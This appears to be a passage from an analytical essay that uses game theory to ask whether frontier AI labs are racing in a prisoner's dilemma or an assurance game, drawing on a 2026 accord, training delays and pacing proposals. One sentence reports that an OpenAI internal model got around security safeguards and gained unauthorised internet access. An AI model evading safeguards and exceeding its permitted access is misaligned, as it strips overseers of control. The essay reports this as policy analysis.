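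Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, as Gan describes it, each company should have internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so in Gan's model it won't slow the race.

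The accord is weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would readily sign a promise that left out the choice they were competing over. Firms in an assurance game might begin with audits so they can later trust each other about speed. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so the audits may do little to reassure rivals.

Delays in training are better evidence because a developer that delays can lose its place in the race. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Such an incident gives a developer a strong reason of its own to stop, so this delay is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to its rivals.

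Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with only two choices, no developer would hold back like this before its rivals had promised anything.

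The six-week delay may not set Anthropic back much, though. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks could still matter if Anthropic couldn't make up the time, because Amodei thinks the leading American firms are usually only a few months apart, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

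In Gan's main case, a laboratory would lose almost 4% of its expected payoff by finishing six weeks late, but in equilibrium it would gain about as much from the reduced danger. The same is true of small delays whenever developers can choose any speed, because they would already have slowed down or sped up if a small change were worthwhile. A short delay therefore leaves a developer almost no worse off in any of the games, so a long delay would be much stronger evidence of which game developers are in.

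Amodei also proposed a waiting period before developers could use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. He suggested that the law start with 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic would try 14 days on its own, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if the rule bound everyone. That makes sense in an assurance game, but it also does in Gan's model, where each laboratory would still gain by breaking the common rule.

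If this is an assurance game, a visible first move should encourage rivals to follow. OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December, but a few days is too soon to expect that, and a rival that wasn't about to start a training run had nothing to postpone.

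### How well the models' assumptions fit

Race models assume that safety slows a developer down or costs it money. Amodei disputes part of this. He says that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that when he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

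In the two-developer example, if a developer that skipped safety lost valuable staff to a rival that paid for it, the loss would work like a fine. Competition for staff could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

This works best for practices that applicants can see and that barely slow the developer down. It seems less likely to make up for a long pause, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Other safety work protects the developer directly. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to improve the security of its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and this also protects its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, so it encourages its rivals to race as well as to be safer. Amodei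 accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

The models also treat each firm as one rational actor, but a firm's employees, managers and investors may want different things. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Investors may care more about the company's lead, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after listing on the stock market. Priorities can also change after a company makes a promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team in 2024 and reportedly broke a commitment to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. A rival deciding whether to trust a company therefore has to consider who will run it later.

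How much the winner takes matters a great deal in Gan's model. Gan varies the prize's share of everything that the laboratories stand to gain, which is 50% in the main case, without changing how much a head start matters:

| Prize as a share of the total | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Nobody has measured this share for real developers. The short gaps between American firms suggest that a leader can't easily shut the others out, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. But AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which Amodei attributes mainly to its growing ability to help build its successors. If having a better model helps a developer improve its next one faster than rivals can improve theirs, a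 lead of a few months could grow. The winner-take-all assumption may therefore become more realistic as AI improves.

Finally, developers in the game-theoretic models can make any agreement they like, whereas American competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers several forms of cooperation, including an agreement to pause development if an AI model crosses a safety threshold. Agreements between competitors can raise concerns that they restrict output or involve sharing sensitive information. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action may deter laboratories from cooperating, even if they would win in court.

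In his first essay, Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Soon afterwards, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies of making an illegal agreement through their leaders' public support for slowing down.

The legal risk makes it harder to tell which game developers are playing. Firms in an assurance game could build trust by telling each other their plans, but they may keep quiet if someone could use their words against them in court. So the lack of an agreement on speed is not good evidence that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government could remove this obstacle by setting the limit itself or by making clear which agreements are legal. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the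 pace of research from agreements about prices or output.

### What would tell the two games apart

The two games lead to different predictions about how developers would behave in some situations:

| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see that one developer has slowed down a lot | They keep racing | They slow down too |
| Developers can check on each other, but nobody can punish a breach | They keep racing | They can hold back together |
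| All the others keep to a limit, and one developer could secretly break it | It breaks the limit | It keeps to the limit |

The first two tests are less clear if developers expect to compete for years, because developers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also match restraint they can see, for fear of a future race. The third test avoids this problem. A developer that holds back only because it fears its rivals' response would break a limit if they couldn't find out until it was too late to respond. In an assurance game, a developer that trusted the others to hold back would have no reason to break the limit. Audits, leaks or court cases could later show what developers had done in secret.

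A developer could also reveal its payoffs by giving up a chance to win. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. If OpenAI did this while it still had a good chance of winning, that would be strong evidence that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

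Developers' requests to governments are weaker evidence, but they may show what developers expect of their rivals. In an assurance game, inspections might be enough. Amodei wants inspections, but also legal speed limits and regulators with the power to halt training. That suggests he doesn't expect every rival to hold back voluntarily, even if it could see the others doing so. He could be wrong, but penalties would do little harm to an agreement in an assurance game, whereas an agreement without them could quickly fail in a prisoner's dilemma.
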